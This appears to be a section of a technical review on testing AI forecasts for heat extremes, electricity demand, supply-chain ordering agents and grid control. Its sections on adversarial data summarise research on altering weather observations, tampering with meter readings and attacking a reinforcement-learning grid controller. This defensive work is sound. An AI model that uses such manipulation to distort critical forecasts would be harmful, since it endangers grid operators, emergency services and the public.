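The threshold-weighted CRPS includes only the part of the integral above a chosen threshold, such as the existing record. It equals the ordinary CRPS calculated after replacing every forecast and observed temperature below the threshold with the threshold value.

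Van Velthoven and colleagues illustrate the scores with an example in which the record is 40 °C, the forecast is centred on 41 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the temperature reaches 43 °C. The forecast gives an 84% chance of a record, so the Brier score is (0.84 − 1)², or about 0.03. This is close to perfect because the Brier score does not measure how far the temperature exceeds the record. The CRPS is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome (2.02 °C) minus half the average distance between two draws from the forecast (0.56 °C), which is about 1.45 °C. The threshold-weighted CRPS is also about 1.45 °C, since nearly all of the error lies above the record.

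If the temperature had reached only 38 °C, the Brier score would have been 0.71 and the threshold-weighted CRPS 0.60 °C, so both scores penalise a false alarm even when no record falls. This matters when comparing the forecaster with a second one who always adds 2 °C and so centres the forecast on 43 °C.

| Threshold-weighted CRPS | Outcome 43 °C | Outcome 38 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast centred on 41 °C | 1.45 °C | 0.60 °C |
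| Forecast centred on 43 °C | 0.23 °C | 2.44 °C |

The exaggerated forecast would look far better in a test restricted to record-breaking days. A test that includes all days also counts its false alarms, and in each of these its error is 1.84 °C larger than the first forecaster's. Researchers can still focus on extremes if they set the threshold in advance and include the days when no extreme occurred.

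### Record heat in 2022

Wessel and colleagues applied these scores to temperatures over land in 2022, for forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. They compared ECMWF's physics-based ensemble with two AI ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the operational version of GenCast. For records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score 24% lower than the physics ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% lower. The threshold-weighted scores, which also reflect how hot it became, improved by similar amounts.

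The AI probabilities were also better calibrated. Records occurred about 48% more often than the physics ensemble's probabilities implied, while WeatherNext 2's probabilities implied a frequency within a few per cent of the actual one. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of the records lay above every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. London's record temperature on 19 July 2022 exceeded every member of the physics ensemble, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier. The AI ensembles still assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred.

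These miss rates are weaker evidence than the scores because they count only cases in which a record was broken, so an ensemble can improve its rate just by spreading its members more widely. WeatherNext 2 also had 64 members to the physics ensemble's 50, which gave it more chances to include the outcome. A standard statistical correction of the physics ensemble, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, cut its miss rate to between 9% and 16%, about the same as WeatherNext 2. But the corrected ensemble predicted records too often, and its Brier score for records was only 14% better than the uncorrected one's. Weather services normally correct their raw forecasts, so the fairest estimate of the AI advantage is the one over the corrected ensemble. That advantage is smaller, but Wessel and colleagues found it at nearly every threshold and lead time.

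### Further beyond the record, and wind

Van Velthoven and colleagues also looked at 2022, but on a coarser grid, with forecasts from two to ten days ahead. They tested WeatherNext 2 and three other AI ensembles: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. They also raised the threshold beyond the old record in steps, measured by how much the month's most extreme value normally varies from year to year.

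For heat forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted scores were 18% to 34% better than the physics ensemble's when the threshold was the old record, and 55% to 62% better when it was two standard deviations beyond the record. At ten days, the advantage at the old record fell to between 2% and 10%. For cold, the advantage at the old record was 34% to 41% at two days and 9% to 17% at ten.

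The gains were weaker for wind. Three of the AI ensembles were 16% to 19% better than the physics ensemble at the old record two days ahead, but GenCast-mini was 29% worse. Ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were both about 5% worse than the physics ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen was still better. A grid operator therefore can't assume that a model that forecasts extreme heat well will also predict a windstorm.

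Even for heat, the AI ensembles' large improvements far beyond the record do not show that they predicted the worst heat better. Only 28 cases in the year were that extreme, and neighbouring cases may belong to the same heatwave. On those 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physics ensemble's. Its overall score was better because it gave less probability to extreme heat that never came, while the physics ensemble forecast such heat about eight times as often as it occurred. Fewer false alarms help emergency services avoid needless evacuations, but that is a different benefit from advance notice of a disaster. For cold two standard deviations beyond the record, all four AI ensembles did better than the physics ensemble on the 203 cases where the extreme occurred.

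The two October papers seem to disagree about the physics ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast too much of the most extreme heat. The papers used different grids and thresholds and compared the forecasts with different datasets.

### Which data count as the truth

Thermometers cover only a small part of the Earth's surface, so researchers usually check global forecasts against an estimate of the weather on a regular grid. One such estimate is ERA5, which has a resolution of about 31 km and uses an older version of ECMWF's model. Another is HRES-fc0, the starting state of each HRES forecast, which has a resolution of about 9 km and used a newer version of the model in 2022. Wessel and colleagues report 622,799 cases of record heat in ERA5 for that year and 795,818 in HRES-fc0, with only 317,268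 in both.

Because the datasets contain such different sets of records, the choice of reference dataset can change which model performs best. Van Velthoven and colleagues took the single-forecast models that Zhang and colleagues had tested and calculated the models' errors on the same heat records, those in ERA5 for 2020, against each dataset in turn.

| Typical error two days ahead | Against ERA5 | Against HRES-fc0 |
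|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 °C | 0.87 °C |
| GraphCast | 1.42 °C | 1.40 °C |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 °C | 1.42 °C |
| FuXi | 1.42 °C | 1.49 °C |

HRES comes last in one column and first in the other, even though the forecasts and events are the same in both. Against each dataset, the models that were trained on it or started from it do better than the others. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of comparing the AI models with ERA5 and HRES with HRES-fc0. This judges each model against its own reference, but it also means that the models are tested on different sets of records. Their result for wind is more robust, because HRES had the smallest error on observed wind records whichever dataset was used to select the events and whichever was used to measure the errors.

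The newer AI ensembles' scores also depend on the reference dataset. Google fine-tuned WeatherNext 2 on HRES-fc0, and it beat the physics ensemble on heat records when HRES-fc0 was the reference. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, the physics ensemble had the better Brier score for records at midnight UTC. With HRES-fc0 as the reference in Van Velthoven and colleagues' test, the three ensembles trained on ERA5 generally lost their advantage near the old heat record, though most regained it at temperatures further above the record. Both papers took their thresholds from ERA5, so a physics ensemble with a slightly different climate may cross them at the wrong times. Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the AI advantage.

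Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both datasets also use their readings. At 5,778 stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics ensemble's for forecasts 72 hours ahead and 19% better at 84 hours. This supports Wessel and colleagues' conclusion that the AI ensembles were better in 2022. But 50% to 52% of the station records were higher than any member of the AI ensembles forecast, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble.

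### Later years, combined extremes and single sites

The October papers give good evidence that AI ensembles can forecast temperatures beyond local records, contrary to the expectation that they would share the single-forecast models' problem. But both papers rely on one year. ECMWF has since increased the resolution of its physics ensemble, and developers keep releasing new AI models, so the 2022 ranking may not hold for the versions in use now. Researchers who repeat the test with models trained on data up to 2021 also have to extend the 1979–2017 baseline, because the later training data may include temperatures that broke the earlier records.

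Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble events elsewhere in a model's training data. London had never reached 40 °C before July 2022, but many other places had. *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*, from the University of Chicago's Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, reports that AI models can forecast events with no local precedent by learning from other regions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which GraphCast predicted well. Weather with no precedent anywhere would be a harder test. Researchers can approximate it by removing all events of one kind from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether it can still forecast them. Zhang and colleagues cite work on another AI model, FourCastNet, which forecast tropical cyclones substantially better when its training data included such storms.

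Both October papers also score one variable at a time, but a power grid may be in most danger when several extremes coincide, such as extreme heat and very little wind. If a forecast correctly gives each a 10% chance, the chance of both together could be anything from zero to 10%. It is 1% if they are independent and 10% if they always occur together. Good separate scores for heat and wind do not show what chance the model would give the combination. Researchers would have to define the combined event beforehand and calculate its Brier score. They would also need many years of forecasts, because combined extremes are rarer than single ones.

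The grids are too coarse to show conditions at a single substation or hospital. A cell in Wessel and colleagues' study is about 28 km from north to south, and one in Van Velthoven and colleagues' study is about 167 km. Both studies use data only from every 12 hours, so they can miss the hottest part of the afternoon, and neither covers the short gusts that bring down power lines.

An operator can run a more relevant test with archived forecasts and a weather station near its equipment. The threshold should be the temperature or wind speed at which the equipment starts having problems, which may be below or above the local record. The operator should set this threshold before looking at the results, score the forecasts for every day, and count a week-long heatwave as one event when judging the amount of evidence. Most sites will have too few extreme events, so operators would need to combine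 results from many sites. Good results at moderately high thresholds do not show that a forecast works at the highest ones.

### Tampering with weather observations

All of these tests assume that nobody has tampered with the observations. Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, showed in simulation that an attacker who altered less than 0.1% of the measurements could make GenCast forecast a false extreme event or miss a real one. That is about as much data as one satellite supplies, and forecasters combine data from nearly a hundred satellites, operated by many countries. A false warning could waste an emergency service's resources and damage its credibility, and a missed storm could lead to deaths.

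Imgrund and colleagues changed the combined estimate of the atmosphere rather than the raw satellite data, so they did not show that anyone could carry out the whole attack in practice. An attacker would also have to keep up the deception as new forecasts replaced old ones. The researchers regard the attack as a threat more from governments and other well-resourced groups than from ordinary criminals.

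A forecast made from bad data can look normal. In *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2*, Shen (2025) started another AI model from completely random conditions, and it produced smooth, coherent weather within a few steps. Forecasters therefore have to check the data before the model uses it.

Weather services already compare each observation with earlier ones, with its neighbours and with their best estimate of the correct value. These checks catch broken instruments and would probably catch crude tampering, but they were designed for natural errors. Imgrund and colleagues also tried a stricter statistical test, which detected at most about 3% of the manipulations, even under assumptions that favoured the defender. Services should keep these checks, but passing them is not evidence that nobody has altered the data.

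Comparing the AI forecast with a physics-based one is another safeguard. A service needs to do this every day, because if it compares them only when the AI model predicts an extreme, it won't check when an attacker has hidden a storm. A disagreement gives forecasters a reason to examine the observations before they issue or withhold a warning, but it doesn't prove tampering, because AI models sometimes detect real extremes before physics-based models do. The two forecasts can also agree despite tampering if both models start from the same altered data.

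Imgrund and colleagues recommend accepting data only from trusted and carefully validated sources for the most safety-critical uses. This addresses the problem more directly than looking for small anomalies, but excluding other countries' satellites may make the forecast less accurate, and an attacker might still compromise a trusted source. The researchers also want developers to prioritize robustness alongside accuracy by systematically testing new models against such attacks. Some newer AI models forecast directly from observations, without first combining them into an estimate of the atmosphere. A weather service that adopts one has to make sure the checks it used to run at that stage still happen.

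## Demand forecasts for electricity and supply chains

Grid operators choose which power stations to start a day in advance, based on how much electricity they expect customers to need. Shops similarly order stock based on expected demand. As with weather forecasts, a low average error is little evidence that a forecast will be accurate on unusual days, such as those when people change their habits. In a supply chain, one firm's forecasting errors also enter the data that the next firm uses.

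### Electricity demand in the lockdowns

Most demand models rely on the weather, the calendar and recent consumption. According to *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020), it isn't difficult to build one that predicts a city's demand a day ahead with an error below 2%. The lockdowns of spring 2020 changed the relation between those inputs and demand across whole countries, which is an example of concept shift. A cold Tuesday no longer meant full offices and running factories, and the training data contained no similar event.

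*Analyzing the Effects of COVID-19 Pandemic on the Energy Demand* (2021) reports that the average error in demand forecasts by Terna, Italy's grid operator, rose to roughly four times its normal level. The first Italian restrictions, on 23 February, had no visible effect on total demand, but those of 9 March had a large one, especially on working days. A model that represented restrictions only as in force or not would have been wrong about one of the two dates.

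The pandemic's effect on demand forecast errors in the United States varied by region. *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020) found larger errors in Florida and New York after the stay-at-home orders than a year earlier. California's errors were smaller than in 2019, but 2019 seems to have been an unusually bad year there, so the comparison may understate the pandemic's effect. In most U.S. electricity markets, errors shrank from May onwards, and *Quantitative Assessment of U.S. Bulk Power Systems and Market Operations during COVID-19* (2021) judged the overall effect limited.

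One quick fix for demand forecasts during the COVID-19 lockdowns was to treat every day as a weekend, which helped but left most of the error. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (2020) reports that a model that did this and also kept adjusting to new data forecast French demand significantly better than the national grid operator. In *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models* (2024), a model given the actual lockdown dates for France and Germany still had trouble capturing the drop in demand.

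### Winter Storm Fern

PJM runs the largest grid in the United States, serving 67 million people. During Winter Storm Fern in late January 2026, it forecast record winter demand that did not occur. Reuters' *Demand at largest US electric grid hovers near winter record* (2026) reports that PJM first predicted 148 GW for Friday 30 January and then cut the forecast to about 142 GW. *Winter Storm Fern* (Romero Luna, 2026), an analysis by PJM's independent market monitor, reports that actual demand stayed below 140 GW throughout the storm.

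PJM's monthly average errors hardly reflected how far off its demand forecasts were on two days in January. In *System Operations Report*, Smith and Kimmel (2026) told PJM's operating committee that the average error over all hours was 1.73% in January, slightly below the 1.78% for December in their previous month's report. The average error at the daily peak rose only from 1.57% to 1.87%. But the forecast issued the evening before was 7.65% too high at the peak on 27 January and 5.41% too high on 28 January. On a peak of 130 GW, an error of 7.65% is about 10 GW, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

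In its own review, PJM (2026) attributed the forecast error to warmer weather than predicted and to schools and government offices staying closed for longer than usual. The weather error was in the input, so even a perfect demand model would have produced a wrong forecast. The closures caused a small concept shift, similar to the one during lockdowns, in which the same temperature goes with less demand. PJM could separate the two effects by rerunning its demand model with the actual temperatures. Any remaining error would come from the demand model.

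Over ten days PJM's customers paid $805 million in uplift, which compensates power stations for running when market prices don't cover their costs. The forecast accounts for an unknown part of that. PJM also scheduled stations early because gas supplies were uncertain and some units can't start in severe cold. Romero Luna credits this caution with cutting outages caused by fuel problems to about 1,600 MW, from about 9,500 MW at the peak of an earlier storm, Elliott.

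### Large loads in Texas

Data centres pose a different difficulty because a single new customer can use as much power as a town and change its consumption for business reasons. Public figures on forecast errors for data centres alone are hard to find. The closest are in ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). ERCOT, which runs the grid for about 90% of Texas demand, separately forecasts "large flexible loads", which are big customers that can cut their consumption at short notice. It does not say how many of them are data centres.

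In a typical week, ERCOT's forecast error for these customers averaged 6.62% (185 MW), but it rose to 16.01% (449 MW) between 4 p.m. and 7 p.m. Electricity supply is often tight in the early evening because solar output fades while households still need power. The error probably rises because flexible customers switch off when they expect high prices, which makes their demand hardest to predict when the operator most needs to know it.

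ERCOT retrains these demand forecasting models every day on the previous 240 hours, so demand from a new data centre appears in the training data within days. But models trained on the last ten days of autumn have no data from the previous winter. ERCOT averages the forecasts of seven models and runs a separate neural network for some extreme weather, which may reduce this weakness.

### Testing in time order

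A forecaster should test a demand model in time order, as it would have been used. For example, the model trains on January to June and forecasts July, then trains on January to July and forecasts August, and so on. The forecaster records each month's error separately. To allow this kind of test, ERCOT keeps its data in time order when it splits them.

Many machine-learning projects assign days to training and testing at random, which can hide large forecast errors. Suppose a town uses 100 MWh a day for 300 days, and then a lockdown cuts this to 70 MWh. A simple model forecasts each day's use by copying the nearest day in its training data. If 80% of the days are randomly assigned to training, nearly every lockdown day in the test has another lockdown day close by in the training data, so the error is almost zero. The town's utility would have experienced errors like those in a time-ordered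 test with monthly retraining, where the model keeps forecasting 100 MWh, 43% too high, for up to a month after the lockdown begins.

Overlapping records make the leak of test data into training worse. In *Detect, Repair and Audit*, a study of tampering with demand forecasts, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) cut hourly data into 256-hour windows starting every 48 hours. Consecutive windows share 208 hours, so a random split would have put most of the test data into training. They instead split their regional data by date before cutting the windows.

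The test must also use the inputs that were available when the forecast was made. A test that feeds the model measured temperatures leaves out the error in the weather forecast, which was one of the two causes of PJM's miss. The utility therefore needs an archive of the weather forecasts the model received, which many may not have. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who believes most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read or why it acted as it did.

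Testing a model on past data in time order can't show how it will handle a kind of event that hasn't happened yet. A model that passed every monthly test up to February 2020 would still have failed in March, when the pandemic abruptly changed demand. Testers can approximate such a change by lowering demand in the test data by, say, 20% from a chosen date and counting how many days the model takes to recover its accuracy.

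### When a shortage costs more than a surplus

Average error treats a forecast that is ten units too high the same as one that is ten units too low. Planners rarely pay the same for both. Suppose a missing unit costs a shop 9 and a spare one costs 1. Let F(q) be the probability that demand is no higher than the stock q. One more unit saves 9 if demand exceeds q and costs 1 if it doesn't, so it is worth adding units until

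9 × (1 − F(q)) = 1 × F(q)

This gives F(q) = 0.9, so the right stock is the 90th percentile of demand, at which the shop runs out one time in ten. In general, the percentile is the cost of a missing unit divided by the sum of the two costs.

If demand follows a normal distribution with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, the 90th percentile is about 126.

| Stock | Chance of running out | Average error | Average cost |
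|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 16 | 80 |
| 126 | 10% | 28 | 35 |

The higher stock has a much larger average error but costs less than half as much. A company that chose its forecasting software by average error would therefore pick the more expensive row of the table. It should instead score each recommended stock q by what it would have cost, which is 9 × (d − q) if the demand d exceeded q and q − d otherwise. Statisticians call this the pinball or quantile score, and it can be used directly in a time-ordered test.

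The formula can set safety stock too low. Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026), in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, simulated a supply chain in which a unit of shortage costs 1.0 a day and a unit in stock costs 0.5, so each firm should accept a shortage about one time in three. The formula gave each firm a safety stock of two units. In a search over many simulated runs, four units cost less for three of the four firms, because their suppliers sometimes ran short too.

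An electricity shortfall can cause blackouts, so it makes sense to plan for more than the expected demand. But the planner should choose that margin openly and add it to an unbiased forecast. If the forecaster has already added a margin without disclosing it, customers pay for both.

### Intervals that widen after a miss

The 90th percentile helps only if the forecast distribution is right, and the distribution is often too narrow after conditions shift. Conformal prediction sets the range from the model's past errors. For an interval that should miss 10% of the time, it finds the size that 90% of recent errors did not exceed and extends the interval that far above and below the forecast. This works as long as future errors resemble recent ones.

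Adaptive conformal prediction, which the statisticians Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the setting after every outcome:

next miss rate = current rate + step × (target − miss)

"Miss" is 1 if demand fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside. The miss rate here is the setting used to build the next interval, not a count of actual misses. With a target of 0.10, a step of 0.05 and a current rate of 0.10,

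- a miss gives 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 1) = 0.055, so the next interval is wide enough for 94.5% of recent errors;
- a hit gives 0.10 + 0.05 × (0.10 − 0) = 0.105, so the next interval is slightly narrower.

Nine hits cancel one miss, which keeps the setting steady when one forecast in ten misses.

The method comes with a long-run guarantee. Adding up the updates over T forecasts gives

actual miss rate − target = (first setting − last setting) / (step × T)

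The setting can't drift far outside the range 0 to 1. Once it falls to zero, the method makes the interval unlimited, so the next forecast can't miss. If it rises above 1, the interval is empty and the next forecast must miss. The right-hand side therefore shrinks towards zero as T grows, whatever happens to demand. In this example, a year of daily forecasts can contain at most 39 misses, against a target of 36 or 37.

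However, the guarantee does not cover when the misses occur. A fixed band of 3% either side of PJM's January peak forecasts would have missed on four days out of 31, or 13%, close to a 10% target. The two largest errors fell on consecutive days at the height of the cold.

The adaptive method reacts to such a run, but not always usefully. Three misses in a row lower the setting from 0.10 to −0.035, which makes the interval unlimited for about a week because each hit adds back only 0.005. An operator can't schedule power stations for unlimited demand and would probably cap the interval, which voids the guarantee. A calm period before the crisis makes things worse, because forty hits in a row raise the setting to 0.30 and narrow the intervals. Seven consecutive misses can then occur before the interval becomes unlimited. A planner who uses the method should therefore also track the longest run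 of misses, their size, and the miss rate on the most extreme days.

### How orders grow along a supply chain

A shop can see what its customers buy, but its wholesaler sees only the shop's orders, the distributor only the wholesaler's, and the factory only the distributor's. Suppose each firm's target is to hold stock equal to the latest week's orders. It then orders enough to replace what it sold, plus any change in that target. In week 2, customers start buying 110 units a week instead of 100.

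| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buy | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Shop orders | 100 | 120 | 110 | 110 |
| Wholesaler orders | 100 | 140 | 100 | 110 |
| Distributor orders | 100 | 180 | 60 | 120 |

In this example, a lasting 10% rise in customer demand causes factory orders to jump by 80% and then fall well below their old level, even though every firm follows a sensible rule. Economists call this the bullwhip effect. Delivery delays, which the example leaves out, make the swings larger.

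A forecasting model at the factory would train on the last row. It would learn the ordering habits of three other firms as well as the public's. If the shop installed new ordering software, the factory's data would change even though customers' habits hadn't. Testers have to simulate the whole chain to check for this, because the other firms' orders can't react to the new model when old data is replayed.

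Researchers have documented the resulting failures for decades in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in which four players run a supply chain. In the standard version, customers buy four units a week, then eight from the fifth week on. As Joo and colleagues recount, John Sterman showed in 1989 that players keep ordering because they neglect the goods they have ordered but not yet received. Croson and Donohue later removed the usual business causes of the swings in orders, such as price changes and unknown demand, but the swings persisted.

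### AI agents that place the orders

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents built on language models play all four roles in the game and compared their costs with those of more than 100 students. Earlier models had roughly twice the students' costs. The small reasoning model Qwen-3 4B had costs 77% below the students', and up to 80% below with better instructions, shared data and spending limits. But its results varied a great deal between 30 runs with identical demand.

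| | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on the task | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

To find the source of this variation, Long and colleagues split the variance of a firm's orders in two. If D is the path of customer demand, then

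Var(order) = Var(E[order | D]) + E[Var(order | D)]

The first term is the variation that comes from demand, and the second is the variation that remains when demand is the same in every run. When the researchers held demand at four units a week, the first term vanished, but the orders still differed between runs. These differences grew along the chain and over time. Asking the model 10 or 100 times and taking the most common answer didn't help. The researchers infer that the models lacked a sound ordering policy and so tended to repeat the same mistakes.

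Two remedies did work. A budget limit on each order reduced costs by 25% to 41% for three of the models. Training on simulated supply chains gave the results in the last row of the table, but that training pooled experience and updates from all four firms. When each firm trained its own model on its own costs, extreme orders remained. This weaker result is more realistic, because real supply chains mostly consist of separate companies that don't share such data.

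Newer models, at least small ones, have the same difficulty. In Amar's (2026) pilot in *MANGO Arena*, three of them ran four-company supply chains. The variance of the retailer's orders was 7 to 25 times that of customer demand, and the variance of the supplier's orders was 13 to 179 times. In normal conditions, a textbook ordering rule also amplified the variance, by about 6 times at the retailer and 41 times at the supplier. Passing on each order received caused almost no amplification and met all customer demand. The agents often ordered nothing for several periods and then a large batch, though they had no reason to in this game.

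With three demand patterns per condition, the pilot can't rank the models, but it shows that a single good run is very weak evidence. When Amar repeated games with the same model, settings and demand, the supplier's figure in one of them went from 8 to 134. A fire at the supplier's plant seemed to multiply the factory's swings by about six in one set of runs, but made almost no difference in the other. The software had also recorded failed calls to the models as orders of zero, so technical faults looked like decisions.

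Better forecasts don't necessarily help such agents. Joo and colleagues warned their agents of a typhoon with a 50% chance of closing a port for three days. The warnings were perfectly calibrated. The first came seven days before the expected landfall, and any closure would start one day before landfall. Goods took four days to arrive, which left two days to order. A closure would deprive the importer of about 12 units of supply, so a proportionate response was for the importer alone to order 0.5 × 12 = 6 extra units.

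The AI agents ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a benchmark chain with a proportionate buffer. Most stocked up even at the wholesaler and the retailer, which the port didn't supply directly. On average, the warning raised costs in every AI-run chain, significantly for two of the four models, but lowered them under the best conventional rule. Even when the port closed, the warning didn't measurably reduce the AI chains' costs. The comparison covers only ten demand patterns, but its results agree with an earlier simulation the paper cites, in which shortage alerts made AI buyers of medicines more than double their stockpiling while total supply barely changed.

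In all these experiments, the agents placed orders themselves. A firm that uses them as decision support can have a buyer approve any order above a set size, which works like the budget limit. The firm should first simulate the whole supply chain dozens of times with the same demand and look at the worst runs as well as the average.

### Tampered meter readings

An attacker can cause the same kind of error by altering the consumption data a forecast is based on. Shi and colleagues tested a defence against an attacker who controls some of the meters and can query the forecasting model, but can't see its parameters or its clean training data. The attacker also knows how the defence works, though not its exact settings.

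The detector compares several kinds of evidence, such as whether the model can predict the later part of a window from the earlier part. If it rejects the data, a second program finds a similar period in the same customer's history and uses it to decide how much to smooth the suspicious readings. On three sets of electricity data and two kinds of attack, the best version had an F1 score above 0.91 out of 1. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are right. The anomaly detector built into a commercial forecasting model never exceeded 0.32. Repair removed 35% to 83% of the distortion in the inputs, and detection and repair together took about 8 milliseconds.

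These scores would change if attacks were rarer in service than in the tests. The researchers paired clean data with attacked versions, so about half of the test cases were attacks. The best design they tested caught 96% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.2% of clean windows. If only one window in 1,000 were an attack, about 4% of its alarms would be correct. The sepsis warnings had the same label-shift problem. The tests also used the same two attack methods as the training, so they don't show how the detector would handle other methods.

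Repair works least well when demand is unusual but genuine. In rare events, it removed only 29% of the distortion, compared with 62% in ordinary conditions, and made the forecast noticeably worse in 9.7% of cases, compared with 2.1%. For 45% of the rejected windows in such events, the program found no past period similar enough and instead forecast that recent demand would continue. That forecast could be badly wrong during a lockdown or a winter storm. An operator who adopts such a defence therefore needs to test it on past storms with no attacker present and count how often it rejects or alters correct readings.

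## Recommendations for operators of the power grid

A demand forecast estimates how much electricity customers will need, but not whether the lines can carry it. When the lines can't, the grid is congested. Germany, for example, has much of its wind power in the north and offshore, while the largest consumers are in the west and south. Managing the resulting congestion cost €2.9 billion in 2024, as Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut report in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026).

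Software can now recommend remedies to transmission operators, the companies that run high-voltage grids, but most of the published evidence about it comes from simulators. The software may do well in a simulator only because the simulated attacker was weak, or because the simulator had a convenient rule that real grids lack.

### Congestion and its remedies

Electricity flows along every available route, with more going where the impedance (the opposition to alternating current) is lower. Suppose a northern substation receives 180 MW from a power station and 120 MW from a wind farm, and sends all 300 MW south over two lines, a short one and a longer one with twice the impedance. The short line then carries 200 MW and the long one 100 MW. If the short line can safely carry only 190 MW, it is overloaded even though the long one has spare capacity.

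One remedy is redispatch, in which operators shift generation from one place to another. If they cut 15 MW in the north and add 15 MW in the south, the load on the short line falls to 190 MW. They have to compensate the generators for this.

The other main remedy is to change the grid's topology, meaning how its parts connect. Inside a substation, lines and generators connect to metal bars called busbars, and a switch joins the bars. Operators could put the wind farm and the long line on one busbar, put the power station and the short line on another, and open the switch. The long line would then carry 120 MW and the short one 180 MW. This costs almost nothing, but the wind farm would then depend on a single line.

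That dependence matters because the N-1 criterion requires operators to keep the grid able to withstand the loss of any single component, such as a line. They therefore treat an overload as congestion even if it would occur only after a failure.

Operators can consider only a few of the possible grid topologies. One of the two European grids that Westerbeck and colleagues studied has 168,596 possible single-substation reconfigurations, and combining three of them with two line disconnections gives more than 10¹⁹ combinations. Software that searches these combinations could find remedies that operators would miss. *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that even simple strategies from GridOptions, the tool in use at the Dutch operator TenneT, could reduce line congestion by 10% to 20%.

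### The Grid2Op simulator

Researchers often test such software in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator developed for Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions started by the French operator RTE and its partners. Every five simulated minutes, a program receives measurements of generation, demand and line flows and chooses an action, which may be to do nothing. Grid2Op calculates the new flows and gives the program a reward. If a line stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects and its power moves to other lines, which may then fail too. A blackout ends the run.

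In these tests, Grid2Op carries out the program's choice directly, so the results show what would happen if a dispatcher accepted every recommendation. They do not measure whether a dispatcher would notice a bad one.

### Faulty and manipulated inputs

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) tests how an existing Grid2Op controller copes with bad data. The controller had learned by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, a method called reinforcement learning. It ran a simplified network of 14 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. The tests altered only the measurements the controller received and left the simulated grid alone, so any harm had to come from the controller's own decisions.

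Three programs disturbed the measurements. The first imitated broken equipment. At each step it had a fixed chance, from 20% to 100% depending on the test, of making one more reading faulty. It set a fifth of the faulty readings to zero, as if the meter had failed, and multiplied the rest by a random factor. Each fault lasted half an hour on average.

The gradient-based program simulated a deliberate attack. It estimated how small changes to each reading would affect how highly the controller rated its best action, then shifted the readings to lower that rating. It could change a reading by at most 10%, because according to earlier research, the usual control-room data checks would miss changes of that size.

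The third program was an attacker that had itself learned by trial and error when and how to do the most damage. It could wait, use changes of up to 10% to steer the controller towards a particular action, or replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number.

Tjhay and colleagues distinguish robustness, which is how well performance holds up under a disturbance, from resilience, which is how well it recovers. Their main measure of robustness is the reward lost over a run. If Rₖ is the reward at step k,

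reward lost = Σ Rₖ (true readings) − Σ Rₖ (altered readings)

They also count the steps until a blackout and the times the controller chose a different action than it would have with true readings. For resilience, they measure how long the reward takes to fall to its lowest point, and then how long it takes to reach the best level the controller regains. In one run under the gradient-based attack, the reward declined for about 190 steps (16 hours) and recovered over the next 110 (9 hours). They make the same measurements for the state of the grid by comparing it with an undisturbed run.

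The results are averages over 35 runs of up to 8,064 steps, or four weeks.

| Disturbance | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Reward and survival, relative to normal | Steps for reward to recover | Steps for grid state to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20% chance per step | 6.1 | Above 90% | 527 | 331 |
| Random faults, a new one every step | 33.7 | Not all above 90% | 405 | 304 |
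| Gradient-based changes | 1.7 | Above 90% | 467 | 452 |
| Learned attacker | 53.4 | Below 30% | 518 | 1,057 |

The controller would have looked robust if it had been tested only against random faults and gradient-based changes. Its good result against the gradient-based attack mostly shows that the attack was weak, since it changed fewer than two actions in every 1,000 steps. The learned attacker changed about 1.6 times as many actions as constant random faults did and caused far more damage, presumably because its changes were better timed. Unlike the gradient-based attack, it could also erase or inflate readings, and the experiment does not separate the effect of better timing from that of stronger attacks.

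Withstanding a test attack is evidence only that a system can resist attackers of similar or lesser ability. Test reports should state what the attacker could observe and alter, and how often the attack changed a decision. If it rarely did, testers need to strengthen the attack until it works and then ask whether a real attacker could do the same.

The recovery times can also mislead. On average, the reward recovered about as quickly under the learned attacker as under occasional random faults. But a blackout ends the run before the reward can recover, so the average probably leaves out the worst failures. Operators should read recovery times together with survival.

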